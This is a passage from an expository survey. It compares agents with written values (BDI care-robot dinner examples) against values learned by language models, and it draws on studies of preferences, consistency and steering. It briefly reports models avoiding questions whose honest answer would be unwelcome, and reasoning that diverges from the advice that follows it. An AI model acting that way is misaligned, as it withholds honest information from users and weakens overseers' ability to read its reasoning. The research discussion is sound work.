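The table also leaves out failures. On most BDI platforms, an agent whose plan fails tries another. For a goal with two plans of one action each, this raises the number of ways the agent can succeed from two to four, because either plan may fail before the other works.

The effect on larger trees surprised Winikoff and Cranefield. In the three-level tree, which has 42 plans, the number of ways to succeed rises from 128 to 6,332,669,231,104. To check their model, they built two small trees in JACK, an industrial BDI platform, and got exactly the sequences of actions the model predicted.

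Winikoff and Cranefield use these counts to measure how hard an agent is to test. Their standard is that a tester should try every path through the program at least once. At a million tests per second, the 6.3 trillion successful paths would take 73 days, and they conclude that testing a whole BDI system isn't feasible. The standard is demanding, but they defend it by arguing that an agent's history affects what it does next, so a plan that works as a first attempt may not work after another plan has failed.

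Value-aware agents are even harder to test, because a count of paths leaves out the contents of variables, including the value states that determine the agent's choice. If a tester distinguishes only low, medium and high states for each of four values, each test can start from any of 81 combinations.

Preventing the agent from trying another plan when one fails would make it easier to test, but it would fail at its goals much more often. Winikoff and Cranefield calculate the failure rates for a three-level tree with three plans per goal and three sub-goals per plan, in which each action has a 5% chance of failing. The agent fails at its main goal 72% of the time if it never tries a second plan, compared with 0.81% if it does.

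An annotation on a plan describes what the plan does when it succeeds. If the robot drives to the pizzeria and finds it closed, it has used some of the user's petrol, but the user hasn't paid for a pizza. A program that records either the full annotation or nothing will make its next choice from the wrong value states. The programmer can avoid this by annotating individual actions, which Cranefield and colleagues' notation allows. But if each lowest-level plan in the four-level tree has one action, and every other plan has one action before, between and after its sub-goals, there are 254 actions to annotate, which takes 1,016 numbers instead of 512.

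### Writing the numbers and keeping them consistent

Even 512 numbers are manageable, since a programmer setting one a minute would finish in less than nine hours. Ordering the plans in the file is quicker because it takes only 85 decisions, one for each goal, but every user with different priorities needs a separate order. If users differ only in their four targets, setting numbers becomes less work at seven users, with 512 + 28 = 540 numbers against 7 × 85 = 595 decisions.

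That calculation assumes that a plan affects everyone in the same way, which is roughly true of a meal's price but not of how much people like it. If each user needs separate scores for desire, every new user adds 128 scores and four targets. That is more than the 85 decisions for a new file order, so the annotations never take less work. The reason to write them would then be that they let the agent respond as the user's shortfalls change, which a fixed order can't do.

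The developers' account of Daimler's prototype, reproduced by Winikoff and Cranefield, gives some idea of the upkeep. Four people worked on the model, and combining their parts without version-tracking tools was a major task. It was also challenging to find context conditions that produced the right behaviour in all ten test scenarios. One variable could appear in many conditions, so changing it could affect a large part of the process.

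Written values would remove some of these difficulties, because programmers would no longer need to put preferences into context conditions. But programmers would all have to score each value on the same scale, which is a new difficulty. If one programmer gives a half-hour walk 4 points for health and another gives a half-hour swim 15, the robot will keep sending its user to the pool, even if swimming is only slightly healthier.

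How much an inconsistency matters depends on which number it affects. In the first of the five dinners worked out earlier, desire is at 20, health at 80, wealth at 110 and sustainability at 50, and the local pizza beats the frozen meal, 5,951.25 to 6,225. The next table shows the effect of changing one annotation at a time.

| Annotation changed | Local pizza | Frozen meal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
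| Frozen meal's desire score, from 10 to 12 | 5,951.25 | 5,949 | Frozen meal |
| Sustainability of driving to the pizzeria, from 7 to 0 | 6,254 | 6,225 | Frozen meal |
| Local pizza's effect on wealth, from −20 to −25 | 6,076.25 | 6,225 | Local pizza |

Adding two points for desire is enough to change the choice of dinner, and so is removing the car journey's doubtful sustainability credit. Raising the pizza's price by a quarter does not change it, because the user has money to spare.

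These changes in dinner may not do much harm. When a small error changes the choice, the agent must have scored the two options nearly equally, and a user who gets the slightly worse meal hasn't lost much. This is a good reply to the objection that the numbers are too imprecise to use, as long as the errors are small and there are few options.

In a large tree, small errors can add up. Suppose that all 128 lowest-level plans in the four-level tree are equally good for health, but that each health score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. Every complete way of achieving the goal uses eight of these plans. An agent that looks for the highest score tends to pick the overrated plan at every choice, so the errors accumulate instead of mostly cancelling out. If the errors are normally distributed and health is all that counts, the chosen combination will look about 19 points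 healthier than it is. A program that adds those points to its record of the user's health will then wrongly shift priority to other values.

### Getting the numbers from people

A programmer who has never met the user is a poor source for many of these numbers. A language model could suggest some of them, but it also lacks information about the particular user. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *value inference* for finding out what people value and how they rank it. The paper divides this into identifying the values that matter in a given context, estimating how each person prioritises them, and combining the results for a group.

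Liscio and colleagues argue that questionnaires about people's values often produce incomplete, hypothetical answers that don't match how people behave. They prefer to observe what people do and the reasons they give for it. Observation alone isn't enough, because values are often implicit in people's thinking, and many people can express them only in concrete situations. They therefore want software to help people reflect on their own choices and discuss them with others. Their paper proposes research and doesn't report on a working system.

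A robot shared by three people needs a way to combine their priorities. Suppose they would give health a weight of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. Choosing the weight with the smallest total distance from all three gives 0.2, which ignores the third person. Choosing the weight that minimises the largest disagreement gives 0.5. This second method treats a minority better, but Liscio and colleagues warn that a single false answer can distort it. If the third person claims a weight of 1 instead of 0.8, this method gives 0.6, while the first still gives 0.2.

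None of this gives the robot a number for how healthy a frozen meal is. The saliences and targets in the program correspond to a person's priorities, but most of the numbers are annotations like this one. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) try to learn both kinds of number together.

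They use Markov decision processes, in which an agent repeatedly observes the state of the world and takes an action, and the next state depends on the current state and the action. Each action in each state has a number for each value. A course of behaviour promotes a value by the total of that value's numbers over its steps. Each person has a weight for each value, with the weights adding up to 1, and prefers courses with a higher weighted sum.

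The program learns the numbers from comparisons. It presents two courses of behaviour and asks which one better promotes each value, then which one the person prefers overall. A standard formula turns scores into predictions. If two courses score *a* and *b*, the probability that the person prefers the first is

$$\frac{e^a}{e^a + e^b}$$

Scores of 3 and 2, for example, give a probability of about 73%. The program adjusts its numbers until its predictions fit the answers. It also groups people with similar weights, assuming that everyone roughly agrees on what each value means. As it learns how to act, it presents further questions about its own behaviour.

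Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this in two simulated environments. In one, firefighters in a burning building balance professionalism (good firefighting practice) against "proximity" (saving lives at all costs). In the other, a car balances reaching its destination (achievement) against pedestrian safety and the comfort of a smooth road. The table shows how often the learned numbers reproduced comparisons the program had not learned from, averaged over ten runs.

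| Environment | Simulated people | Overall preference | Each value separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | 15 | 96.8% | Professionalism 96.7%, proximity 95.1% |
| Car | 28 | 90.8% | Achievement 88.6%, safety 88.3%, comfort 74.8% |

The car results show that a program can predict people's choices fairly well while misjudging one of the values behind them. This matters more for a value-aware agent than for one that only imitates. If a passenger starts to care more about comfort, the car will rely more on the numbers it learned least well, and any explanation it gives in terms of comfort will be less reliable.

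An earlier version of the method, which learned only from a fixed set of comparisons, reproduced 91.5% of the firefighters' overall preferences. According to Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, it still led to incompetent behaviour because the learned numbers did not generalise to how the environment works. A high score on comparisons is therefore weak evidence that an agent will act well when it searches for the best option. The newer version's behaviour was close to the best possible, although in the firefighter environment only 47.1% of the groups it found had behaviour exactly on the known set of best trade-offs.

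Simulated people answered all of these questions, according to "true" numbers and weights that the researchers chose. Each simulated firefighter gave 300 answers before the further questions began, and each simulated passenger gave 400. Real people would get tired and contradict themselves, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that real applications will need fewer questions.

An agent could also learn people's values by watching them act instead of asking them questions. *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) combines comparisons with demonstrations of behaviour. It uses the firefighter scenario again, and route choice on a road network inspired by Shanghai's. Demonstrations are hard to interpret because many different sets of numbers can fit the same behaviour. In route choice, for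 example, the values are correlated. If the fastest road is also the least polluting, a driver who takes it may care about time, clean air or both.

Some work has used real data, but on single choices instead of sequences of actions. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) sorted travellers into groups by their stated preferences, and the groups also reflected why people were travelling, such as for shopping or business. This suggests that some apparent differences in values between people are differences between their trips. The learned meanings of the values were also difficult to interpret, which is a drawback in a method meant to make values explicit.

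The two 2026 papers test their methods in Markov decision processes, not in BDI programs. Connecting the methods to a BDI agent seems possible in principle. A programmer could run each plan in a simulator, add up the learned numbers for its steps and use the totals as annotations. But this requires a simulator of the user's home, which is much more work than writing 512 numbers. Somebody would also still have to set the targets, because comparisons show only which of two plans is healthier, not how much health is enough.

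### Missing plans, missing numbers and changed meanings

Even good numbers only cover situations that somebody considered. Suppose the care robot's user has an operation and can't swallow solid food. None of the four meals is now suitable, and the robot has no plan for making soup.

Winikoff and Cranefield's calculations suggest that such gaps can matter more than unreliable actions. In the three-level tree with three plans per goal and three sub-goals per plan, if each action has a 1% chance of failing, the agent fails at its main goal only 0.006% of the time because it can try other plans. If there is also a 1% chance, each time it looks for a plan, that none is usable, it fails 1.1% of the time, nearly two hundred times as often, because trying again doesn't help with a goal that has no usable plan.

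Missing annotations are less obvious because the agent keeps running. In Cranefield and colleagues' design, a lowest-level plan without an annotation scores zero on every value. Suppose someone adds a plan to order from an expensive restaurant and forgets to annotate it. If wealth overrides every other value, the robot will choose the restaurant over toast, because toast lowers wealth by 1 point and the restaurant is scored as not lowering it at all.

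The same mistake has the opposite effect in Winikoff and colleagues' norm-aware commuter, which can never choose a plan that has no valuing. This is probably safer, but it can leave the agent with no plan. In either case, a short script can catch the mistake in advance by listing every lowest-level plan without a number.

A script can't detect a score that has become outdated. If the user develops diabetes, a sugary frozen meal should no longer score 10 for health, but nothing marks the old annotation as wrong. Liscio and colleagues point out that people interpret and prioritise values differently in different contexts, giving the example of someone who usually puts freedom above safety but reverses the order during a pandemic. A reversed priority is easy to fix because the programmer only has to change the saliences for the goals concerned, but if the meaning of health changes, the programmer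 may have to review the health scores of all 128 lowest-level plans.

The list of values may also leave out something important. A lonely user might care most about having company at dinner, but the robot's four values don't include company, so it has no reason to suggest eating with a neighbour.

### Planning, borrowing a number or asking

A robot with no plan for soup could compose one if it had a planner that builds new plans from basic actions. The planner needs a description of what each action requires and changes. It also needs annotations on the actions, because nobody has scored the new plan. Cranefield and colleagues' program would also have to update the solver's constraints while the agent runs. A planner can only combine actions it already has, so it may find a way to heat soup and put it in a bowl, but it can't make a purée if the robot has no action for blending food. The owner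 also loses the ability to read every plan before the robot uses it, which is one of the main attractions of a written plan library.

When a new plan has no numbers, the programmer could let it inherit them from a broader category. If every plan in the category "travel on foot or by bicycle" adds 4 to health, a new plan for cycling to the pharmacy does too, without anybody entering the number. Sixteen categories would reduce the 512 numbers for the four-level tree to 64, plus any exceptions. Exceptions are the difficult part, because a plan such as cycling to fetch ice cream belongs to both a healthy category and an unhealthy one, and somebody has to decide how to combine them. Inheritance also spreads mistakes. If 4 points is too high for a user with a bad knee, every plan that inherits the number will be wrong for that user.

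Asking the user is often the simplest solution, and it fits Liscio and colleagues' view that people express their values best in concrete situations. A BDI agent can ask about a specific choice because it knows which one it is about to make. It can also work out whether the answer could change that choice. In the meal example, the robot chooses the frozen meal if its desire score is at least 12, to the nearest whole number. The robot needn't ask if it is sure that the score is between 6 and 11, but it should if the score could be anywhere from 8 to 14. But the user has to be awake, willing and able to answer, which a care robot can't always count on, and the program has to turn "I quite like it" into a number.

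All these remedies depend on the robot noticing that something is wrong. It can detect a missing plan or annotation by itself, but it can detect a changed meaning or a missing value only indirectly, for instance when the user keeps sending back the frozen meal. Liscio and colleagues discuss a similar case in which Amber takes part in an online consultation about pandemic rules, and her software agent attributes values to her that differ noticeably from those of society as a whole. The agent considers whether the list of values omits something she cares about, whether it has misread her behaviour, and whether she disputes the difference. It then asks her specific questions, such as why she supported a particular proposal.

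The care robot would need to investigate in the same way, because a rejected dinner has several possible causes and each needs a different correction. If the robot has overestimated how much the user likes the meal, it needs to change one annotation. If it has the user's priorities wrong, it needs to change a salience. If the user wants company, it needs a fifth value and up to 128 new annotations. In that last case, if the robot only lowers the frozen meal's desire score, it will start serving pizza and the user will still be eating alone.

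## Values written in a program compared with values learned by a network

A care robot programmed with four values never suggests eating with a neighbour unless somebody adds a fifth value for company. A robot that runs on a language model might suggest it on the first evening. A language model is a neural network that developers train to continue text, and then train further to give answers that people rate highly. The text includes a great deal about loneliness and dinner, so nobody has to annotate 128 plans. But there is no file that shows how much weight the robot gives to company compared with health.

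Suppose the neighbour leaves a pot of lentil stew on the doorstep. The written robot has no plan for serving it, because its programmers listed only two kinds of pizza, a frozen meal and toast. The language model can read the neighbour's note and consider whether to serve the stew. How far the user should trust either robot with dinner depends partly on what kind of values it has and how well anyone can identify them.

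### What it means to say that a network has values

A network has learned values if its choices show stable priorities. Suppose a model recommends stew over pizza, walking over driving and an early night over a late film, and keeps doing so when somebody rewords the questions. "It values health" is then a good summary of its choices. The model's tendencies depend on billions of numbers called weights, and no single weight stands for health.

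If a user tells a language model that she is diabetic, the model will use this fact in the current conversation, but its weights stay the same. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, contrast this with older rule-based systems, which keep any fact that a person enters.

A value written into a program is a part of the program that helps cause the agent's choices, whereas a learned value is at first only a summary of a network's choices. Researchers have to check whether that summary holds in new situations and whether anything inside the network corresponds to it. Their evidence comes from the network's answers, its behavior, and its internal activity.

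### Choosing between outcomes

The simplest method is to ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a pet parrot, and 23 models. They presented each pair in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first. They then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome an average utility *m* and a variance *v*. To compare outcomes 1 and 2, it calculates

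$$z = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{v_1 + v_2}}$$

The probability that the language model prefers outcome 1 is then the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. If stew has an average utility of 1.0, pizza 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.18, *z* is 0.6 / 0.6 = 1 and the model should choose stew about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, in which the model chose A over B, B over C and C over A. The fitted utilities also implied some disturbing trade-offs. In GPT-4o's case, one life in Japan was worth about as much as ten in the United States, although the model's answer to a direct question might contradict this.

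Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices, and that a real value should also carry over to new cases. If a model prefers the stew to a cinema ticket, it should still prefer the stew if the neighbour makes a better stew. They took 100 of the earlier outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best, then had the model choose between every version and each of 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. The model passes a comparison if it never chooses a better version less often than a worse one.

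The 16 model configurations passed 59.5% of these comparisons on average, with scores from 10.1% for a model without assistant training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with step-by-step reasoning. When models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, so the failures don't come from confusion about which version is better. Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4, raising the smallest from 25.3% to 58.2%. Size helped less reliably, because the middle size did better than the largest with or without reasoning.

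The test is strict in that a single reversed answer out of 20 is enough to fail a comparison, though the results usually lay close to a steadily rising curve. It is also lenient, because a model that always rejected the stew, however good the stew became, would get a perfect score. This leniency may partly explain the high score of Opus 4.6, which also had the smallest share of comparisons with a statistically clear upward trend (58.0%).

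The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The models seem to have broad priorities but much less order in the details, much as a person can reliably prefer a house to a bicycle and still waver when someone changes the bicycle slightly. But the details matter most when a robot is choosing between two fairly similar dinners.

### What models say and what they do

A model that states a preference doesn't have to act on it, so in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose. In one experiment, the models picked which of two questions to answer, from a set of 200 covering subjects from troubleshooting to relationship advice. In another, they picked between pieces of professional work. The researchers cut off the professional work after 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words, without warning the models.

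The models had similar preferences about questions. They favoured explaining concepts and avoided ethical judgments and product recommendations. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, by 310 points on the Elo scale used in chess. This means a model would choose such a question only about 14% of the time over one that was otherwise equal. This result depends on labels that the models gave the questions, and they agreed only moderately on the labels. A care robot with this tendency might avoid telling its user that the neighbour's stew is too salty for her blood pressure.

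More capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences, as Mazeika and colleagues had found for stated choices. Several models also had large position biases, which Wang and colleagues corrected for statistically. A robot reading a menu has no such correction, so it might choose a dish partly because the dish is listed first.

Other researchers have compared a model's statements about a value with its later actions or recommendations. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) combined 12 countries, 11 topics and 56 values from Schwartz's theory. For each combination, they asked each model whether it agreed with the value, then had it choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. With two actions per combination, there were 14,784 actions in all.

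The best model, GPT-4o-mini, had an F1 score of only 0.564, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the match between its statements and its actions, although the two disagreed in just 15.5% of cases. The score is low because it focuses on the values that the model rejected and gives no credit for the many cases in which the model both endorsed a value and acted on it. The 15.5% figure is more useful to a user who wants to know how often the robot contradicts itself.

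The values that models select also match their advice only weakly when they write it in their own words. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, collected 4,941 requests for advice. For each request, a model first labelled each of Schwartz's ten values as one the advice should encourage, discourage or treat as neutral, and then wrote the advice. Another model judged which values the advice expressed. On a shared sample of 500 requests, four models had F1 scores, averaged over the three labels, between 0.40 and 0.50. Random answers would score about 0.30.

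Asking the models to reason first lowered the score for three of the four. This should worry anyone who hopes to oversee a robot by reading its reasoning. But part of the gap probably comes from the method. The researchers treated advice as neutral on any value it didn't mention, and good advice about whether to accept a neighbour's stew may mention only two or three. The judging model also agreed with human annotators only fairly well, so even a perfectly consistent adviser would have lost some points.

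The answers a model is allowed to give can change how closely the values it states match the values it favors in dilemmas. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ranked 16 values for each of 24 models in two ways, by asking about the values in the abstract and by presenting dilemmas. When models had to pick a side every time, the two rankings for the largest Llama 3.1 model correlated at about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when that model could also answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions. When models could give those answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because so few definite choices remained.

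A forced choice can therefore produce a ranking even when the model has no settled one. A person asked whether honesty matters more than kindness might well say "it depends", which is often a sensible answer. The robot with programmed values can't give that answer, because its targets and saliences always produce a number.

A model's actions can also reveal trade-offs that it describes badly. If a model diagnoses an illness whenever it puts the probability above 20%, it is treating a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimated such ratios from models' decisions in four medical settings. The models were fairly consistent, but all of them had difficulty describing their own ratios or adopting ratios the researchers gave them.

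All these studies use questions that researchers prepared. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) instead examined 308,210 conversations from ordinary use of Anthropic's Claude models during one week in February 2025. A language model labelled the values in each conversation, which gave 3,307 different values. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of conversations and "professionalism" in 22.9%, while three quarters of the values each appeared in fewer than 0.04%. Many values depended on the subject of the conversation. For example, "healthy boundaries" came up especially often in relationship advice.

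Human reviewers accepted 98.8% of the labels they checked. But the labels record how often a value appears, not how much it matters. A model may be professional in thousands of easy conversations and stop as soon as professionalism conflicts with something else. Claude strongly resisted what the user wanted in only 3.0% of conversations, so most of the data has little open conflict that could show which values it puts first.

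### The same model as a chatbot and as an agent

A care robot also has to act over many steps, such as opening the door, reading the note, checking the fridge and perhaps phoning the neighbour. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests such agents on 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated environments. Each task puts two values in conflict without naming them. The values are drawn from the 332 in 28 psychological inventories.

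A task might require an agent to choose between family loyalty and privacy when deciding whether to tell a daughter about her father's appointment. Each real task comes with two example courses of action, one for each value, and a list of observable differences between them. A language model uses this list to score the agent's actions. Psychologists checked the environments, tasks and scoring rules. The researchers tested 14 models, three of them with four different harnesses, the software that supplies a model's tools and returns the results of its actions.

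With the simplest harness, the models had broadly similar priorities. On an inventory of 14 everyday values, privacy ranked in the bottom two for all 14 models, and family loyalty ranked in the top two for ten. An agent with these priorities would probably tell the daughter.

Dong and colleagues also gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks, and reported very different priorities in the two settings. This is good evidence that a questionnaire is a poor guide to an agent's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the values themselves changed, because the researchers measured one set by counting answers and the other by having a model judge long records of actions. Their theorem proves only that the two value profiles match for every input if and only if the chatbot and the agent turn inputs into behaviour in the same way, and whether they do is an empirical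 question.

Changing the harness changed the results too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked conformity seventh of ten values with the simplest harness and second with one called OpenClaw. The same harness could also shift two models' scores in opposite directions. Codex lowered GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness from 5.96 to 3.29 but raised Kimi K2.5's from 4.18 to 7.67.

Across all comparisons, 74% of scores varied by more than one point between harnesses, and 26% by more than two. Some of this may be chance. The benchmark averages about 26 tasks per value, and if each score had a standard error of half a point, scores from four harnesses with no real effect would typically span about one point. Dong and colleagues consider the harness effects as large as the differences between model families, but they compare families using averages over many values, which vary less than single scores. On privacy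 alone, the 14 models range from 2.3 to 4.9. The larger differences between harnesses are harder to attribute to chance, and they suggest that a value profile is a property of a model and its software together.

A BDI agent with the same targets and annotations also chooses a different dinner if the programmer changes the plan library or the solver's formula. But the programmer can trace that change to a line of code.

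### Looking inside the network

If a network has something like a value, its internal activity may reflect it. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's internal activity, to predict the utilities they had inferred from its choices. The probes were more accurate in larger models. A successful probe shows that the activity contains information about the utilities, but the network may not use that information when choosing.

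Researchers can test whether a network uses its representation of a value by changing the network's internal activity and seeing whether its answers change. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) does this with value vectors, which are directions in that activity associated with expressing particular values. It tests whether pushing the activity along such a vector changes a model's answers to Schwartz's questionnaires and its responses to dilemmas in which values conflict. Such a change is better evidence of use than a probe's result, because the researcher has intervened on a possible cause.

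In *Steering Geometry* (2026), plots of the vectors place similar values close together and opposing ones, such as conservation and openness to change, further apart, much as on Schwartz's circle. But a network that had learned only how people talk about values might show the same pattern, so we can't infer from it which values the network prioritizes.

### Testing both robots on the stew

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that runs a value-aware BDI agent and a trained network on the same tasks. Bădică and colleagues compare the two technologies only in general terms. *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) places methods on a continuum from entirely imposed to entirely inferred morality, and the two robots are near opposite ends of it. For now, any comparison has to combine separate studies with what we can infer from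 each design.

The user's daughter can open the program in a text editor and find the four targets, the saliences and the numbers attached to each meal. She can ask the language model what matters most, but its answer may be wrong. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options with four attributes each, such as a drug's efficacy and safety, and then name the attribute that mattered most. The named attribute matched the one the researchers inferred from the model's other choices only 61% of the time.

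The same experiment had more encouraging results on prediction. Freedman and Toni fitted a weighted sum of the four attributes to a model's choices on 400 problems, and it correctly predicted 80.4% of the model's choices on 100 new ones. A formula much like those in value-aware BDI agents therefore describes much of what these networks do, at least when someone has already reduced the options to four labelled attributes. The robot with written values is still easier to predict for anyone who has its current value states and beliefs, because they can run the formula and get its exact choice. A user without those numbers may predict the robot no better than they could predict the network.

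If the user stops caring about sustainability, a programmer can set that value's salience to zero without changing any other number. Changing one value in a network tends to change others. *Value Portrait* (2025) reports that steering GPT-4o towards power raised its score for achievement by 0.49 and lowered its score for universalism by 1.10. Schwartz's theory predicts both effects, so the network resembles people in this respect. But a user who wants a robot to stand up to delivery firms may not want it to give less weight to everyone else's welfare.

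Retraining can make a more lasting change. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model towards the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in scenarios it wasn't trained on. The retraining may also have changed the model's views on unrelated subjects, such as dinner.

Some properties of the robot whose values are written in a program have short proofs. Once desire is at its target, the frozen meal dominates both pizzas, so neither pizza can get a better total, whatever the saliences and however poor or ill the user is. For a large network, a tester usually has to rely on samples instead. If the model serves a suitable dinner in all 3,000 random trials, the tester can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand trials, but only in situations like those in the test. The proof is also limited, since it concerns the numbers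 for health, and the user may still dislike the frozen meal or react badly to it.

The robot with written values does worst with the stew. It serves pizza and leaves the pot on the doorstep. A programmer could add a plan for the stew with, say, 12 points for desire, 12 for health, none for wealth and 18 for sustainability. On the first of the five evenings worked out earlier, the stew would then have a total of 5,712, against 5,951.25 for the local pizza, and the robot would serve the stew. But the programmer would arrive too late for that meal. The language model can judge at once that lentils are nutritious, and it may ask the neighbour whether the stew contains anything the user is allergic to.

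A badly chosen number does more damage when values are written in a program than when a network learns them. Suppose the programmer types 150 instead of 15 for the frozen meal's sustainability. The robot then serves the frozen meal instead of the pizza, because the frozen meal's total falls from 6,225 to 5,000. It also records sustainability at 200, twice the target, and ignores that value until it has decayed by 100 points. Once somebody notices the error, they can fix it by deleting the zero and correcting the stored state.

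The network has no annotation where someone could make this mistake, and one careless rating among many thousands in its training probably does little harm. But if many raters preferred flattering answers, nobody could remove the effect by deleting a digit. The models that Yamin and colleagues tested did not reliably follow the costs they were given, which is a problem for users who enter correct costs, though it could protect a user who enters a wrong one.

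### Are written values safer?

People who prefer written values often have an argument like this in mind:

1. The written values determine what the agent chooses.
2. The labels on those values mean what readers take them to mean.
3. People who read the values therefore understand what the agent is aiming at, and can correct it when it aims at the wrong thing.

Written values determine the choice in only part of a typical program. In Cranefield and colleagues' design, the order of plans in the file still determines the choice for some goals and after some failures. However, a programmer can list the places where values have no effect and reduce their number. We can't yet do this for a language model, because nobody has a complete account of what produces its answers.

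The claim about labels is weaker. Replacing "health" with "v2" throughout the program wouldn't change the dinners the robot serves. All the meaning comes from the annotations and measurements, so a reader who sees a high target for health may expect vegetables when the program gives 10 points to any frozen meal. This differs from the complaint that labels are inert, because these labels do affect the choice, but they can do so in ways the reader doesn't expect.

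Learned values have the same problem, since researchers choose their labels too. A high loyalty score on Agent-ValueBench means that the agent's behaviour matched a scoring list headed "loyalty", but a reader may picture something quite different. So doubts about labels weaken the case for written values without favouring learned ones. A designer could test written labels by showing readers the values and asking them to predict several dinners. If most readers got the same dinner wrong, the designer would know which label or number to check.

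Even accurate labels don't guarantee oversight, because somebody has to read the numbers, and a medium-sized plan library may contain hundreds. Some trade-offs also aren't listed. The care robot's formula implies a rate at which it gives up health for pleasure, but the rate changes with the shortfalls and appears nowhere in the file. A reader who thinks to calculate it can do so in a few minutes, whereas Mazeika and colleagues needed a large set of comparisons to find GPT-4o's exchange rates between lives.

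Part of the safety people see in the robot with written values comes from its limited set of plans. It can't order a hundred pizzas or lock out the neighbour because it has no plans for doing so. A BDI agent without any values would be equally safe in this respect, and a programmer could give a language model the same short list of permitted actions. Written values add the chance to find a bad priority before it causes harm and to correct it precisely. This is an advantage for a robot with a small set of tasks, but it shrinks as more numbers are added and the people who understood them leave.

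### Can only learned values cover an open world?

The opposing argument starts from the pot on the doorstep:

1. An open world keeps producing situations that nobody listed.
2. Written values apply only where somebody has written an annotation or a measurement.
3. Learned values apply to any situation that the network can take in.
4. Only learned values can therefore cover an open world.

Unlisted situations keep turning up when people live together. The claim about written values is right about annotations but too strong about measurements. A program that defines a healthy meal by its salt, fibre and calories could score the stew if it had those figures, but a pot without a label doesn't provide them. The definition also leaves out whether the user can chew lentils. Measurements therefore extend written values a fair way beyond the list, but only where the robot has the information it needs.

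Most of the argument rests on the claim about learned values, which combines giving an answer with applying a value. A network will nearly always give an answer about the stew, but it applies a value only if that answer follows from the same priority that guides it elsewhere. The results of Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the answer often doesn't, at least in fine comparisons, and consistency varied widely by subject. With reasoning switched on, models passed 89% of the comparisons about life and species but only 39% of those about personal freedom. Whether an old woman may eat a salty stew against her doctor's advice is partly a question about personal freedom.

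Defenders of learned values can reply that people are inconsistent too, and that an inconsistent judgment about the stew is more useful than none. This seems right for dinner, where the robot can make up for a mediocre choice the next day, but it is less convincing when the mistake is permanent. A robot with learned values always has an answer, so it may give the user an unfamiliar pill. A robot with written values leaves the pill in the packet if it has no plan for it, which is sometimes safer, but it would also do nothing if the user urgently needed the pill.

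The word "only" is the weakest part of the conclusion. A network could estimate the salt and fibre in the stew while a written rule set how much they matter. A robot with written values but no plan for stew could also carry the pot inside and ask whether the user would like some, if it had one general plan for unexpected food.

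## Agents that combine written values with trained models

An agent can combine written values with a trained model, for example by applying a written rule to a network's estimate of the salt in the neighbour's stew. People who build such agents hope to cover unforeseen situations while keeping a program that others can read. Bădică and colleagues describe a "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" that held back older rule-based systems, because experts had to enter their knowledge largely by hand and the systems failed on anything outside it. A trained model can supply some of the knowledge that the experts did not enter.

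The designs differ in which part is written rather than trained, and what a designer can guarantee depends mostly on this choice. In some, a BDI program keeps its goals and plans, and a language model only translates between the program and its user. In others, the written part is a set of hard rules that constrain a learner, or a list of weights that a language model reads. In the least structured designs, the written part is a single sentence in the model's instructions, such as "the user values tradition".

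### A language model inside a BDI program

Agiollo and Omicini organise their survey around the components of the basic BDI loop, because a trained model can take over any of them. In the stew example, a model might turn a camera image into the belief that there is a pot on the doorstep, propose the goal of serving the contents, write a plan for heating them, or choose between two plans. They also warn against "eliminativism", the tendency to discard beliefs, goals and intentions because a language model seems to work without them. Discarding them would leave the programmers of a value-aware agent with no goals or plans to attach values to.

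ChatBDI leaves the most to the program. *Let Me Talk to You!* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) presents it as a way for people to talk to existing Jason agents without changing their source code. When ChatBDI starts, it sends each agent extra plans for reporting its beliefs and the events its plans respond to. When a user types a sentence, ChatBDI finds the reported item closest in meaning. A language model then rewrites the sentence in the agents' message format as a statement, a question or a request. The agent handles the result like any other message, using its own goals and plans.

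ChatBDI does not change the written value formula an agent may use to select plans, so any proof about that formula still holds for the beliefs and goals the agent has. But the translation affects those beliefs and goals, and it is often wrong. In tests on ten subjects, such as banking and cooking, ChatBDI found the right item for 82.9% of sentences. The language models classified the kind of message correctly 63.6% of the time on average, although the best exceeded 90%. They produced exactly the right content 25.2% of the time, and got both the kind and the content right 17.5% of the time.

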